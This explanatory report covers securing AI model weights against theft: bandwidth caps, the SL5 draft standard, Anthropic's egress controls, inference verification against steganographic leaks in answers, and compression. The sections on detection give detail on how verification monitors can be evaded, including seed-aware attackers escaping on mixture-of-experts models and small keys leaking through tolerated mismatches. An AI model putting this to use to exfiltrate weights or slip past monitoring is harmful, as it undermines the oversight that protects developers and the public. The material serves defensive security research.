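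The largest uncertainty was how the size of a model's total lifetime output compares with the size of its weights. Greenblatt expected the two to be within a few orders of magnitude of each other. Greenblatt later found the strategy somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models that reason for longer. Open models grew to 2.8 trillion parameters in 2026, which weakens that concern, although the sizes of most closed models are unknown.

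Even if the cap works perfectly, an intruder who controls the inner data centre can run the model there without supervision and send out only the answers, much as Dziembowski's virus could impersonate its victim during a break-in. Greenblatt considered this much less bad than losing the weights, but still capable of causing "huge problems". The misuse should end when the company regains control of its machines, whereas a thief could keep using a stolen copy.

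### The SL5 draft standard

Greenblatt's plan was one researcher's sketch, but a similar cap appears in a draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026). The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, published the draft in March 2026. The draft thanks the head of security at OpenAI and the deputy head at Anthropic, among others, but notes that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

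SL5, or Security Level 5, is the highest level on a scale that the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, introduced in 2024. The draft describes the opponent as equivalent to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of published research, who spend years on one operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. The Task Force wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It began with measures that take years to prepare, including the cap, special buildings and special hardware.

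The protected models would run on a network with no connection to the internet or any other network. Within it, the computers that can read the weights would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated areas that each occupy a single facility. Training, answering questions and studying a model's internal workings would take place there, using only software the company had tested and signed in advance. Researchers could not write and run code interactively inside an enclave. They would work in the rest of the network, where AI systems could also carry out experiments under restrictions.

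Hardware would cap the rate at which data could leave each enclave. Thiergart and colleagues intend the cap to prevent theft of the weights "even if attempts go undetected". They would add monitoring, searches for hidden data and plans for responding to an attack, but the cap is supposed to work even if all of these fail. An intruder would have to get the weights through the cap into the wider network, which has no outside connections, and then out of that network.

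The draft says the cap requires protected models to be "substantially larger than required outputs crossing the boundary". If they are not, the company has to use other controls. The draft suggests several ways to meet this condition. The company can place systems that need a lot of data from the model inside the enclave. The enclave can remove the model's reasoning from its answers, or send out a summary of many results instead of each one. A protected model can also send out a high-level plan for an experiment for weaker models outside to carry out.

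*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* extends the last idea with a design in which the most capable model has the tightest limit and only answers short questions from a weaker "gateway" model, which writes the full text. This gives the most protection to the model that would be worst to lose, but the weaker model may not understand or convey everything the stronger one could have said.

The condition is easier to meet in the SL5 design than in Greenblatt's because the SL5 network has no public users, so a company could not use it to sell access to a model over the internet. The network is mainly intended for a company whose AI systems do much of its research, where a model's value comes mostly from internal work. In a talk the year before, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) listed as an open question whether companies could keep running models for users at all at this level. The SL5 draft allows it for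 internal users. The optimistic view is therefore most plausible for models that a company uses only internally.

The draft acknowledges that the restriction to a single facility may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, or may require very different methods from those used today. A company may have several enclaves in different places, but it may not connect them directly by network. Any transfer above the cap has to travel on encrypted physical media, in practice drives that someone carries between sites.

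The conflict is hard to avoid because each round of training corrections is about as large as the weights, so a cap that stops the weights from leaving will generally stop the corrections too. At 100 GB a day, one round for DeepSeek-R1 would take more than 13 days to cross the boundary. Thiergart and colleagues give the speculative example of training in which sites exchange corrections once a day on physical media. They also ask for evidence on whether several encryption devices in a row could make a long-distance connection safe enough against a government. A company that trains each model in one place would avoid the problem.

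### How low the cap would have to be

The SL5 draft requires a cap low enough to make theft infeasible "within acceptable time scales" but leaves the threshold as an open question. The cap could be set so that stealing a model would take until it was no longer worth having. In the discussion under *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, Rinberg gives two years as an example of a long enough delay, because newer models would by then be meaningfully different.

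A cap of about 1.4 GB a day, or 127 kilobits per second, would make a 1 TB file take two years to transfer out. That is around seventy times lower than the 100 GB a day in the single-wire example. For a 5.6 TB file, a cap of 7.7 GB a day would give the same delay. If the thief could shrink the file to a tenth of its size, the cap would have to be ten times lower.

Two years may be longer than necessary to keep a commercial rival from catching up. If a company replaced its best model every six months, a thief would have to start again each time, and a partial copy of the old model would be of little use. But a model that could help someone build a weapon stays dangerous after better models appear, so two years may be too short to guard against that risk.

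### A limit simple enough to check

Supporters also value the cap because people can check that it works. In the same discussion, Rinberg argues that a company should be able to confirm this easily, since the limit needs fewer than 200 lines of code or is "literally just the width of a wire". Rinberg cites the security writer Bruce Schneier's maxim that complexity is the worst enemy of security. Thiergart also argued in the 2025 talk that a more complex system gives attackers more places to attack, and that reaching SL5 would require radically simpler systems.

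A cap is attractive partly because a slow cable requires no technical advance comparable to those needed for other measures in the SL5 draft. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even when an intruder controls the computer around them, but it notes that current chips fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, some of the protection depends on a separate processor, and commercial designs are not built to resist physical attacks. Chip companies take years to develop new security features. The draft also requires companies to screen incoming data for material meant to manipulate their models, although reliable screening is an unsolved research problem.

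Greenblatt's plan keeps this advantage, even though it needs two matched compression systems and probably a custom way of packaging messages. Those parts fit useful answers under the cap, and the security of the weights does not depend on them. If the compression fails or an intruder takes it over, customers may get slow or useless answers, but no more data can leave than before.

User demand rises and falls during the day, and one reader objected that the cap would have to be high enough for the busiest periods. A cable fast enough for those periods has spare capacity at night, which a thief could use. Rinberg's answer is a standard method called a token bucket (unrelated to the tokens of a language model). The system's data allowance grows at a steady rate, and some of it can be saved for busy periods, while the daily total stays fixed. This fits more useful traffic under the same daily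 limit, but it requires a device that keeps a running count, which is harder to check than a slow cable.

The easy audit also covers only the cap. To rely on the cap, a company has to know that every outgoing connection passes through it, that the incoming cables are one-way, and that nobody can secretly raise the rate. The simplest way to prevent a secret increase is to use a cable that cannot carry more data, because an intruder would have to replace it by hand. Checking the other two conditions means inspecting the whole site, including equipment unrelated to serving the model.

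## The view that a cap buys time to detect theft

A cap can be too loose to make theft infeasible and still be worth having. If copying a model takes ten days, defenders who notice on the ninth can cut the connection and leave the thief with an incomplete file, which is probably useless. On this view, the cap has to satisfy only one condition:

size of the file ÷ cap > time to notice the theft + time to stop it

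If defenders need two weeks to detect and stop a theft, a cap of about 70 GB a day is low enough to protect a 1 TB model, whereas delaying the theft by two years requires a cap of about 1.4 GB a day. If they can react within a day, the cap can be just under 1 TB a day, or about 93 megabits per second. A looser cap leaves room for many more customers, but it makes the protection depend on alarms and people. An intruder who evades every alarm could copy the model within about two weeks under the looser caps, but would still need two years under the tightest one.

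### Three speeds of theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) divides thefts by how long they take. The paper predates Rinberg's work on compression and has different co-authors, one of them at Anthropic. A fast theft is over before anyone can intervene. A theft that takes days or weeks gives a security team the chance to notice and stop it. If a theft takes months or years, the model may no longer be worth having by the time it is complete.

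Under a cap of 100 GB a day, stealing 1 TB takes ten days instead of a minute or two, which gives the security team time to stop the theft.

The cap has to cover all of a site's connections together. The paper's example of a fast theft is an intruder who controls 10,000 servers and has each one send out a ten-thousandth of the weights, which is 100 MB for a 1 TB model. If the company limited each server separately to one megabit per second, one server would need 93 days to send the whole file, but 10,000 servers would finish in 13 minutes.

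Any working alarm also forces the intruder to choose between moving quickly, which risks discovery, and keeping to a rate that the defenders cannot tell from normal traffic. Rinberg and colleagues concentrate on how fast an intruder can take data undetected, because that rate decides whether a hidden theft takes weeks or years.

### Anthropic's egress controls

Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls" in May 2025 and described them largely as a way to detect theft. A theft would show up as unusual bandwidth use, and security systems could then block the suspicious traffic. The company wanted this to eventually work even against an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems.

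A longer document from the same month, Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), calls the control "experimental", whereas many of the company's other new measures followed established practice. It also says that limiting outgoing data had a side benefit, because staff had to find out what was leaving the company's internal systems, which improved their ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic thought it might eventually have to confine the weights to "airgapped" networks, which have no outside connection, and saw the egress controls as a step toward this.

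Anthropic still listed the egress controls among its ten notable protections in August 2026, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the cybersecurity blog ai.rud.is about the company's risk report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress controls have known weaknesses.

The August report also gave reasons to expect theft to become harder to prevent. Anthropic keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, attackers are improving faster than defences, and stealing the weights becomes more attractive as the company closes easier ways to exploit its models. New capacity is a particular problem for a cap because every new site has its own outgoing connections.

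In a May 2026 update to its safety roadmap, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years, by which time it thought powerful AI might exist. By October it had built prototype environments to measure how much isolation would slow its staff down, though it had put less effort into physical security to match. It planned to run some of the systems that serve its models in isolated environments "in the near future".

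The May 2025 announcement gave neither the cap's rate nor an estimate of how quickly Anthropic would notice a theft, so outsiders could not check whether the cap was low enough. Two incidents that ai.rud.is reports from the August document suggest that noticing a breach can take much longer than responding to it. In one, in April 2026, contractors at outside firms that label data for Anthropic obtained a key to some of its models. Anthropic shut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but by then one model had been accessible for about two weeks. A cap of 100 GB a day would let out 1.4 TB in that time.

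In the other incident, filters against biological weapons misuse were switched off for all traffic from such firms between May 2025 and April 2026. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have caught. Neither incident involved stolen weights, and a jump in outgoing data is probably easier to spot than the misuse of a valid key. But an alarm can fail for eleven months without anyone noticing, so a company that relies on a looser cap has to test its alarms regularly.

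### Room for busy hours

An alarm for unusual traffic works best when the cap is close to what customers use. A cap set only by a cable's speed cannot be that close, because the cable has to be fast enough for the busiest hour. If a company sends customers 50 GB of answers a day and traffic in the busiest hour is three times the average, the cable can carry 150 GB a day. A thief who uses only the 100 GB of spare capacity can remove a 1 TB model in ten days without delaying customers.

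A token bucket, which allows bursts within a fixed daily total, reduces this spare capacity. If the company sets the total at 60 GB, only 10 GB a day is left for the thief, and the same theft takes 100 days. The company should also limit how much unused allowance can build up. If the bucket holds at most 10 GB, a thief who empties it at once gets 1 percent of the file and then has to wait for it to refill.

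A thief who took all 10 GB would raise the day's traffic by a fifth. That increase is easy to notice if demand is steady, but not if demand often changes by a fifth from one day to the next. A genuine surge will also sometimes reach a tight daily limit, and the company must then delay answers or raise the limit. If it raises the limit routinely, it may mistake a theft for a surge.

### Theft hidden in ordinary answers

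A thief can avoid using spare capacity by hiding the weights in answers that the server would have sent anyway. Hiding data inside ordinary-looking content is called steganography. Rinberg and colleagues study a case in which an intruder controls the server that runs the model, and an accomplice outside poses as a customer to collect the answers. The amount of outgoing data looks normal, so counting bytes does not reveal the theft.

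Language model output is well suited to hiding information because the words are chosen partly at random. At each step the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the serving program draws one of them. An intruder who controls the draw can pick tokens that look random but carry information.

The earliest proposed defences examined the text of the model's answers. A simple filter can flag answers that contain long strings of numbers, but an intruder can encode the same data as words. In 2024 Adam Karvonen, who later worked on the verification paper, proposed a filter based on perplexity, which measures how unlikely a text is according to a language model. A second model, trained on normal traffic, would score each outgoing message and flag those with unusually high perplexity. Rinberg and colleagues regard this as an easy first line of defence that a capable attacker can evade,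 because text can carry hidden data and still read naturally.

Better filters of this kind are unlikely to solve the problem. Rinberg and colleagues cite a 2002 theorem that, if ordinary cryptography works, some method of hiding data in a random source can escape any practical test of the output. A related result is more useful to defenders. Text that looks exactly like normal output cannot carry more hidden information than normal output has randomness. A company can therefore reduce the leak by making its server's random choices predictable to an inspector.

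### Replaying the answers

Inference verification does this by checking that an answer is the one the model should have given. ("Inference" means running a trained model to produce output.) The process has four steps:

1. The serving program takes all its random choices from a seed, a starting number that determines every later "random" number.
2. A trusted log records the question, the answer, the seed, and the versions of the model and the software.
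3. An isolated verification server picks logged answers at random and works out which token the seed should have produced at each position.
4. The security team investigates if the differences are too large or too frequent.

With a fixed seed, an honest server can in principle give only one answer to each question, so an intruder who changes any token to carry data creates a mismatch.

Replaying an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because a model writes one token at a time but can read a finished answer in a single pass, calculating the probabilities at every position. According to Rinberg and colleagues, reading is typically three to ten times faster. Replaying also keeps one mismatch from affecting the rest of the comparison, because the verifier judges each token based on the tokens the server actually sent before it.

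Checking a small sample of answers can be enough to detect theft. If 1 percent of answers contain hidden data, 460 random checks have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them, and 12,460 checks have the same chance of including at least a hundred. The paper's sampling analysis assumes 1 TB of text a day in messages of 2 KB, or 500 million messages, so 12,460 checks would cover only 0.0025 percent of a day's traffic. But the selection has to be secret, or the intruder will use only the answers that nobody checks.

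### Harmless mismatches

Honest servers also produce mismatches. Computers round numbers after each step of a calculation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum. On an AI chip, the order depends partly on how many requests the chip is handling together. When two tokens are almost tied, a slightly different sum can change which one the model outputs.

To see how common this is, Rinberg and colleagues sent one question to OpenAI's 4o-mini model 1,000 times with the same seed. At about 95 percent of the points in the texts, every answer that had reached that point continued with the same token. Nearly all the other points had two continuations. When they ran a smaller open model, Llama-3.1-8B, on their own equipment, 99.8 percent of the points had only one continuation. Much of the variation therefore comes from how a large service runs its models,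 and a company could probably reduce it.

A verifier that tolerates harmless mismatches leaves the intruder some room. If it would accept only one token at a position, that position can carry no hidden data. If it would accept two, the choice between them can carry one bit, and in general:

hidden bits at a position ≤ log₂(number of tokens the verifier would accept)

Adding this up over an answer gives a limit on how much data any method can hide in it. In the paper's experiments, rounding could change the outcome at about 2 percent of tokens. With two choices at each of these tokens, the average would be about 0.02 bits per token. Rinberg and colleagues call this a simplification, since an attacker might find questions that produce more such tokens.

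### The November 2025 result

Rinberg and colleagues tested the method on four open-weight models with between 3 and 30 billion parameters. They used 500 questions from a public collection of chatbot conversations and limited each answer to 500 tokens. On the largest model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, their detector limited the hidden data to less than 0.5 percent of what the tokens could carry. That slows a thief down by a factor of at least 200, so stealing a 1 TB model that could otherwise be sent out in a day's traffic would take more than 200 days.

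The paper gives the traffic in this example as "1000Gb" a day, but its figure of one day is correct only if "Gb" means gigabytes. A token is about 16 bits, or two bytes, so 1 TB corresponds to 500 billion tokens. A leak of 0.5 percent would be 5 GB a day, or 0.08 bits per token.

The factor of 200 assumes that without the detector, the thief would fill every answer with weights, which customers would notice immediately. A thief who wanted the answers to read normally could not use all 16 bits of each token, so the detector slows such a thief by a factor of less than 200. However, 0.5 percent is an upper limit, and Rinberg and colleagues expect real leaks to be well below it.

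The paper gives two different false alarm rates, meaning the share of honest tokens that the detector wrongly flags as dangerous. The rate is below 10⁻² (1 percent) in the abstract but 10⁻² percent (0.01 percent) in the list of contributions. At 1 percent, an honest 500-token answer contains five false flags on average. At 0.01 percent, about one such answer in twenty contains a false flag, which is still 25 million answers a day for a service that sends 500 million. Either way, a company cannot treat every flag as a sign of theft. Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine flags from many tokens, because defenders do not know in advance whether a thief will use one customer's answers or spread the data over thousands of customers.

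### Adding up the evidence

*Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) took up that question. Warr, who works at Anthropic, was also an author of the earlier paper. The researchers first turned the old rule into an alarm that went off at the first token that looked implausible on two measures, and tried it on four models. The alarm went off in 98 to 100 percent of the series of 250 honest answers, because numerical noise occasionally produces such a token. It also completely missed one of the two simulated attacks, because that attacker used only plausible tokens.

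The result may also help explain the inconsistent false-alarm rate. On Llama-3.2-3B, the alarm went off in 98.4 percent of the honest series. This implies that about 4 of the 250 test answers contained a flagged token, or roughly one token in 13,000. That rate is close to the headline result of 0.01 percent, which was for a different model.

Their replacement looks at whole answers and keeps a running score. Merely checking for a mismatch would be nearly useless, since between 41 and 87 percent of honest answers contained at least one. The test therefore gives more attention to mismatches at points where one token was clearly ahead, because rounding rarely changes the outcome there. The score starts at 1, and after each answer the test multiplies it by

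factor = 1 + λ × (A − q)

A is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, q is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the test reacts. The test sets λ using only earlier answers. If q is 10 percent and λ is at its maximum of 5, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 5.5 and an unsuspicious one halves it. Three suspicious answers in a row would then raise the score from 1 to 166, and a fourth would raise it above 900. The full test uses seven such scores, each with a different threshold for a suspicious mismatch, and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200.

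On honest traffic, the score behaves like the money of a gambler whose odds are fair or slightly unfavourable. A gambler who starts with 1 coin and cannot borrow has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching 200 coins. With an allowance for errors in estimating q, the chance that honest traffic ever sets off the alarm is at most 1 percent, however long the test runs.

This guarantee assumes that the questions, the model and the equipment stay the same as when the company estimated q. If any of them changes, the company may have to estimate q again. The server must also have been uncompromised at the time. If an intruder was already leaking data, the test would treat the leak as normal.

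Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues simulated one attacker who could see the seed and one who could not. Knowing the seed lets an attacker imitate harmless mismatches much more closely. For each setting, they drew 1,000 series of 250 answers from their test data. The next table shows how soon the test caught the attacker without the seed, and how often it caught the attacker with the seed at the highest leak rate they tried.

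| Model | Honest tokens that mismatch | Without the seed: median answers before the alarm | With the seed: bits leaked per token | With the seed: series caught within 250 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.40% | 6 | 0.036 | 100% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.55% | 9 | 0.047 | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1.65% | 14 | 0.030 | 0% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 1.75% | 10 | 0.046 | 1.7% |

The test caught the attacker who lacked the seed in every series and flagged no honest series. That attacker leaked between 0.10 and 0.18 bits per token, so part of the difference in detection comes from this attacker's higher leak rate. A company can limit an intruder to this weaker attack by keeping the seed, and the random numbers derived from it, on a machine the intruder does not control. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues do not assume that the seed stays secret once an intruder has taken over the whole server.

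The two models on which the informed attacker nearly always escaped are mixtures of experts, like Kimi K3. They produced three to four times as many harmless mismatches as the other two, which made the leak harder to detect. One possible reason is that a small rounding difference can send a token to different experts. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues point out that four models are too few to establish this, but it would matter for Kimi K3 and other large models of this kind.

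At 0.03 bits per token and 500 tokens per answer, stealing 1 TB would take more than 500 billion answers, far more than 250. A longer test might still miss the leak, because the score rises over time only if suspicious answers are more frequent than q.

The experiment estimated q from only 125 honest answers per model, so its estimates were very conservative. Even for a kind of mismatch that never occurred in those answers, the estimate of q is 5.6 percent. With 12,500 answers, it would be 0.06 percent. A company with real traffic could therefore set a much stricter test, but the harmless mismatches that do occur would remain.

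### Protecting the verifier

An intruder who can take over the serving machines may be able to take over the verification server too. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the verification server is honest and that the log is complete and cannot be altered. If the log recorded the answer the model should have given while a different one was sent, the replay would find nothing wrong. The method also requires that the intruder cannot choose the seed, because the choice of seeds can carry information without producing a mismatch.

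These assumptions are easier to meet for a verifier than for the main service. The verifier does not have to be fast, so it can run simple, rarely changed software on separate hardware under a different team. If the company knows roughly when the intrusion began, it can run a version of that software from before that date. The verifier needs its own copy of the weights, which makes it another target for theft. But it has to send out little more than a verdict on each answer, so a very low cap on its outgoing data would cause no inconvenience.

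The method also has to reproduce the shortcuts companies use to serve models quickly. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together. Some versions accept any draft that is likely enough, even if the large model would have generated different tokens. This gives an intruder more acceptable tokens to choose from unless the verifier also checks the small model.

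Anthropic is trying to put the idea into practice. In October 2026, it reported building a prototype that runs on the systems serving its customers and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. As part of this work, it began cryptographically signing all token traffic inside the company so that its systems can detect any later change. The signatures had already exposed one extremely rare but harmless fault. The update does not include an estimate of how much hidden data could still get through.

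If verification detects a leak, the company still has to stop it. It can isolate the suspect machine, slow down the accounts that receive suspicious answers, or ask those customers for an explanation. It could also hold back every answer until the verifier approves it, and generate a new one if the check fails. That would prevent some leaks, but it would delay answers to customers and require checking all traffic instead of a sample.

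### What can still leak

The highest leak rate that went entirely unnoticed on Qwen3-30B-A3B was 0.03 bits per token. At that rate, a very large service producing 500 billion tokens a day would leak about 1.9 GB a day, so stealing 1 TB would take about 530 days. Compressing the weights first would shorten that time proportionally.

The theft takes 530 days only if every answer carries hidden data and the thief can collect them all, but most answers go to ordinary customers. If the thief's accomplices request five billion tokens a day, they receive 1 percent of the traffic, and the theft takes about 146 years. Rinberg and colleagues recommend checking the identity of heavy users and blocking any outgoing message that doesn't answer an incoming question. Both measures make it harder for a thief to collect more of the traffic, unless the thief can also intercept other customers' answers.

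A cap adds to this protection by limiting the number of tokens in which data can hide. At two bytes per token, a cap of 100 GB a day lets out 50 billion tokens. If each token leaked 0.03 bits, stealing 1 TB would take more than 14 years, even if the thief collected every token. Without verification, the same cap would allow the theft in ten days if nobody noticed that the outgoing data was not real answers.

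The simulated attacks also depended on technical details about the model's choices that some companies do not give to customers. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that Anthropic's interface does not return these details, but they think a slower leak would still be possible without them.

A cap does not protect small secrets. At 0.03 bits per token, leaking a 256-bit cryptographic key takes about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens each. If that key unlocks an encrypted copy of the weights that the thief already has, the model's size no longer delays the theft.

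## The view that compression undoes much of the protection

The calculations so far have mostly assumed that a thief must send as much data as the company stores. Sceptics reply that he could send far less. A company keeps its weights in a form that chips can use immediately and that gives customers good answers. The weights don't need to do either during the transfer, so a thief can compress them until the model barely works, send the smaller file and repair the model afterwards.

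Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) make this case in the most detail in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*. They conclude that a thief could shrink weights 16- to 100-fold "with minimal trade-offs", which would cut the time for a theft from months to days. In 2024, Brown and Mazeika had put the figure at up to 16-fold in *How Does LLM Compression Affect Weight Exfiltration Attacks?*

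### Compression without loss

Ordinary file compression restores the original exactly, and it shrinks weight files by a third at most. In the common 16-bit format, BF16, each weight has one bit for its sign, eight for its exponent and seven for its digits. The exponent gives the rough size of the number, like the power of ten in scientific notation. Eight bits allow 256 exponents, but most trained weights fall in a narrow range and use only a few of them. In the models that *ZipServ* (2026) examines, the seven most common exponents cover more than 95 percent of the weights.

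Giving shorter codes to more common exponents reduces the average space an exponent takes from 8 bits to about 2.6. The sign (1 bit) and digits (7 bits) look random and do not compress, so each weight shrinks from 16 bits to about 10.6, a saving of 34 percent.

Existing methods come close to this limit. The method in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* shrinks the file by 30 percent, and the restored model's outputs match the original's bit for bit. *Huff-LLM* (2025) cites reductions of 17 to 33 percent from earlier work. *Unweight*, by Galicer, Nikulin and Branch at the internet company Cloudflare, reduces a whole model's size by only 22 percent because it compresses just the layers that hold about two-thirds of the weights.

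Compression saves less when weights are already stored in fewer bits, because less of the storage is wasted. Finn's *In search of wasted bits* measured a wide range of open models and found that the weights carried information worth about 66 percent of their storage at 16 bits, 80 percent at 8 bits and 93 percent at 4 bits. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one method saved up to 26.9 percent, more than the roughly 20 percent implied by Finn's 8-bit figure. At 4 bits, however, the values look almost random, and *Lossless Compression of Neural Network Components* (2025) reports useful savings only on the scaling factors.

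A 7 percent saving would reduce the Kimi K3 download from 1.56 TB to 1.45 TB. At 100 GB a day, that would shorten a theft of about 16 days by about one day.

### Compression that damages the model

Quantization saves much more because it does not preserve the original exactly. For everyday use, the rounded model has to run fast and still satisfy customers. Rounding to 4 bits reduces quality very little. *K2-Horizon* (2026) reports that the open K2-Horizon models' average score on three tests fell by 0.74 points when both the weights and the intermediate results of the calculation were rounded to 4 bits, and that the loss disappeared when only the weights were rounded. *ThinkBit* (Sukthanker and Cameron, 2026) describes simple rounding as close to lossless above three bits but much harder at two.

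Brown and colleagues drop the requirements that unpacking be fast and that the unpacked model work well, as long as further training restores it. They replace each short run of weights with the closest match from a shared list of typical patterns, and store only the match's position in the list. With 256 patterns of eight weights each, one byte stands for eight weights, or 1 bit per parameter. Longer patterns can use less than 1 bit per parameter, which is impossible if every weight has its own code.

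### How compression changes the odds

Brown and colleagues imagine a thief who controls the servers that run the model but cannot carry a drive out of the building. Defenders inspect the outgoing traffic, so the weights have to leave hidden in answers to accounts that the thief controls. The time this takes is

days = (size × compression ratio) ÷ (output per user per day × accounts × usable fraction)

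The compression ratio is the compressed size as a share of the original, so it is 1/32 for 32-fold compression. The usable fraction is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. If defenders have the same chance p of noticing the theft on any given day, and noticing it ends it, then

chance of success = (1 − p)^days

The worked example uses a model roughly like OpenAI's GPT-4, with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB. Each user receives ten pages of text a day, which is 240,000 bits. The thief controls 200,000 accounts, or 0.2 percent of an assumed 100 million daily users, and can use a tenth of the data they receive. This yields 600 MB a day, so the theft takes 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, without compression and 188 days with 32-fold compression. If the chance of the theft being stopped is 0.1 percent each day, compression raises the chance of success from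 about 0.2 percent to 83 percent.

The results change greatly if the service also sends other media. The next table uses the paper's estimates of one image, 30 minutes of voice and 30 minutes of video per user per day.

| What users receive | Output per user per day | Time, uncompressed | Time at 32-fold compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 30 KB | 6,000 days | 188 days |
| Text and images | 1.5 MB | 118 days | 3.7 days |
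| Text, images and voice | 30 MB | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| Text, images, voice and video | 1.2 GB | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

One image a day per user speeds up the theft 51-fold, more than the assumed compression does. The thief then succeeds 89 percent of the time even without compression. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the systems that produce images, voice and video. The servers that hold the weights would then need to send out only text, so they could have a much lower limit.

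The 83 percent figure also depends heavily on p. At 0.1 percent a day, defenders take 1,000 days on average to notice the theft. At 1 percent, the 188-day theft would succeed only about 15 percent of the time. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that p should probably rise with the thief's activity, but their formula doesn't account for this.

The fraction of the text that can carry hidden data matters just as much. A tenth of the text is about 5 hidden bits per word, a rate taken from research on hiding data in text. Checking answers by replaying them on a trusted machine would leave far less room. At the 0.03 bits per token that went undetected in the test by Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues, the transfer would take about 62 years instead of 188 days. They tested only text, so a service that also sends images would need a comparable check for those.

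### What the experiments support

The 32-fold compression in the example leaves half a bit per parameter. To measure how well a model performs after such compression, Brown and colleagues compressed two small open models, trained them further and gave them MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25 percent.

| Model | Bits per parameter | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 16 (original) | 56.5 |
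| | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 70.5 |
| | 3.01 | 65.5 |
| | 2.26 | 61.2 |
| | about 1.5 | 48.5 |

The strongest result is the score of 54.9 at 1.15 bits. AQLM, a leading method for everyday use, left the same model scoring at chance level at that size. The knowledge did not come from the repair training, because the same training on random weights produced a score of only 25.6. The paper calls this 16-fold compression, although going from 16 bits to 1.15 is about 14-fold.

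The larger model did much worse. At about 1.5 bits it lost roughly half of its margin over guessing and scored below the undamaged 1.5B model. The repair may explain the difference, since Brown and colleagues trained the small model on 1 billion tokens and the larger one on only 50 million. More training might have closed the gap, but nobody has shown this.

Compression can also cause damage that doesn't show up in multiple-choice scores. At 1.15 bits, the small model's average loss when predicting text rose from 3.28 to 3.69, which made it as uncertain as if it were choosing among 40 equally likely tokens instead of 27. Sukthanker and Cameron found a larger discrepancy when they left out steps of their own 2-bit method. Average accuracy on seven standard tests stayed between 53.7 and 54.8 percent, but accuracy on a set of harder mathematics problems fell from 43 percent to between 28 and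 37 percent. Brown and colleagues did not test whether their repaired models could still reason at length, which is much of what makes a frontier model worth stealing.

The figures of 100-fold and above have weaker support. They come from an experiment in which Brown and colleagues compressed the weights of Llama-3-70B 160-fold, to 0.1 bits per parameter, with little apparent error. The researchers measured error as the average squared difference between the original and compressed weights, and did not have the resources to test what the compressed model could do.

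That measure is a poor guide to ability. It gets smaller when the weights themselves are smaller numbers, as they often are in larger models, even if the relative damage is the same. Information theory also gives a reason for doubt. If weights were independent draws from a bell curve, a copy with R bits per weight would have a squared error of at least

2^(−2R) × the variance of the weights

This error is 0.4 percent of the variance at 4 bits per weight, 50 percent at half a bit and 87 percent at 0.1 bits. Real weights do not fit these assumptions exactly, though Finn was surprised to find that they look statistically independent. Unless Llama-3-70B has much structure that such measurements miss, a copy at 0.1 bits per weight has lost most of the detail, and the repair would have to restore it.

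### Models already stored at 4 bits

Brown and colleagues measure their compression against a baseline of 16 bits per parameter, but many developers now release models at about 4.5 bits. Compressing such a file to 1.15 bits per parameter shrinks it only about 4-fold. There may also be less room for further rounding, because developers often train these models for the 4-bit format, and Finn found that the weights adapt to fill it.

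The best evidence on models of frontier size comes from *GSQ* (Dadgarnia, Tabesh and colleagues, 2026). They compressed most of the weights in two Kimi models, each with about a trillion parameters, from 4.5 to 2.13 bits per weight, without retraining the whole model to recover accuracy. Kimi K2.6's score fell from 90.0 to 87.8 percent on a mathematics competition and from 87.2 to 83.2 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The older Kimi K2.5 lost more on the science questions, from 89.3 to 76.6 percent.

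Dadgarnia and colleagues suspect that the sample text they used to choose the rounding for K2.5 was partly to blame, because it was mostly mathematics and code. Results from a smaller Qwen model support this explanation. Its science score fell from 83.8 percent before compression to 70.7 percent with the narrow sample, but only to 76.8 percent with a broader one.

Tests of ability also support the claim that larger models are easier to compress. At 2.13 bits per weight, Llama-3.1-8B lost an average of 5.2 points and Llama-3.1-70B lost 3.4.

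Below 2 bits per parameter, the evidence is mixed. *BiSCo-LLM* (2026) describes this range as substantially harder than 3 or 4 bits. In *BitsMoE* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts at 1.6 bits solved 54 percent of a set of school mathematics problems that current models mostly get right, and an 80-billion-parameter one solved 67 percent. But Dadgarnia and colleagues credit an earlier method, QMoE, with getting below 1 bit per parameter at trillion-parameter scale.

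Labels can exaggerate how small these files are. Sukthanker and Cameron point out that popular "2-bit" versions of two Qwen models store between 2.4 and 3.6 bits per parameter, because their makers keep sensitive parts at higher precision. Their own method shrank a 14-billion-parameter model from 29.5 GB to 3.74 GB, close to a true 2 bits per parameter. The compressed model still solved 94.8 percent of the harder mathematics problems, compared with 97.5 percent before compression.

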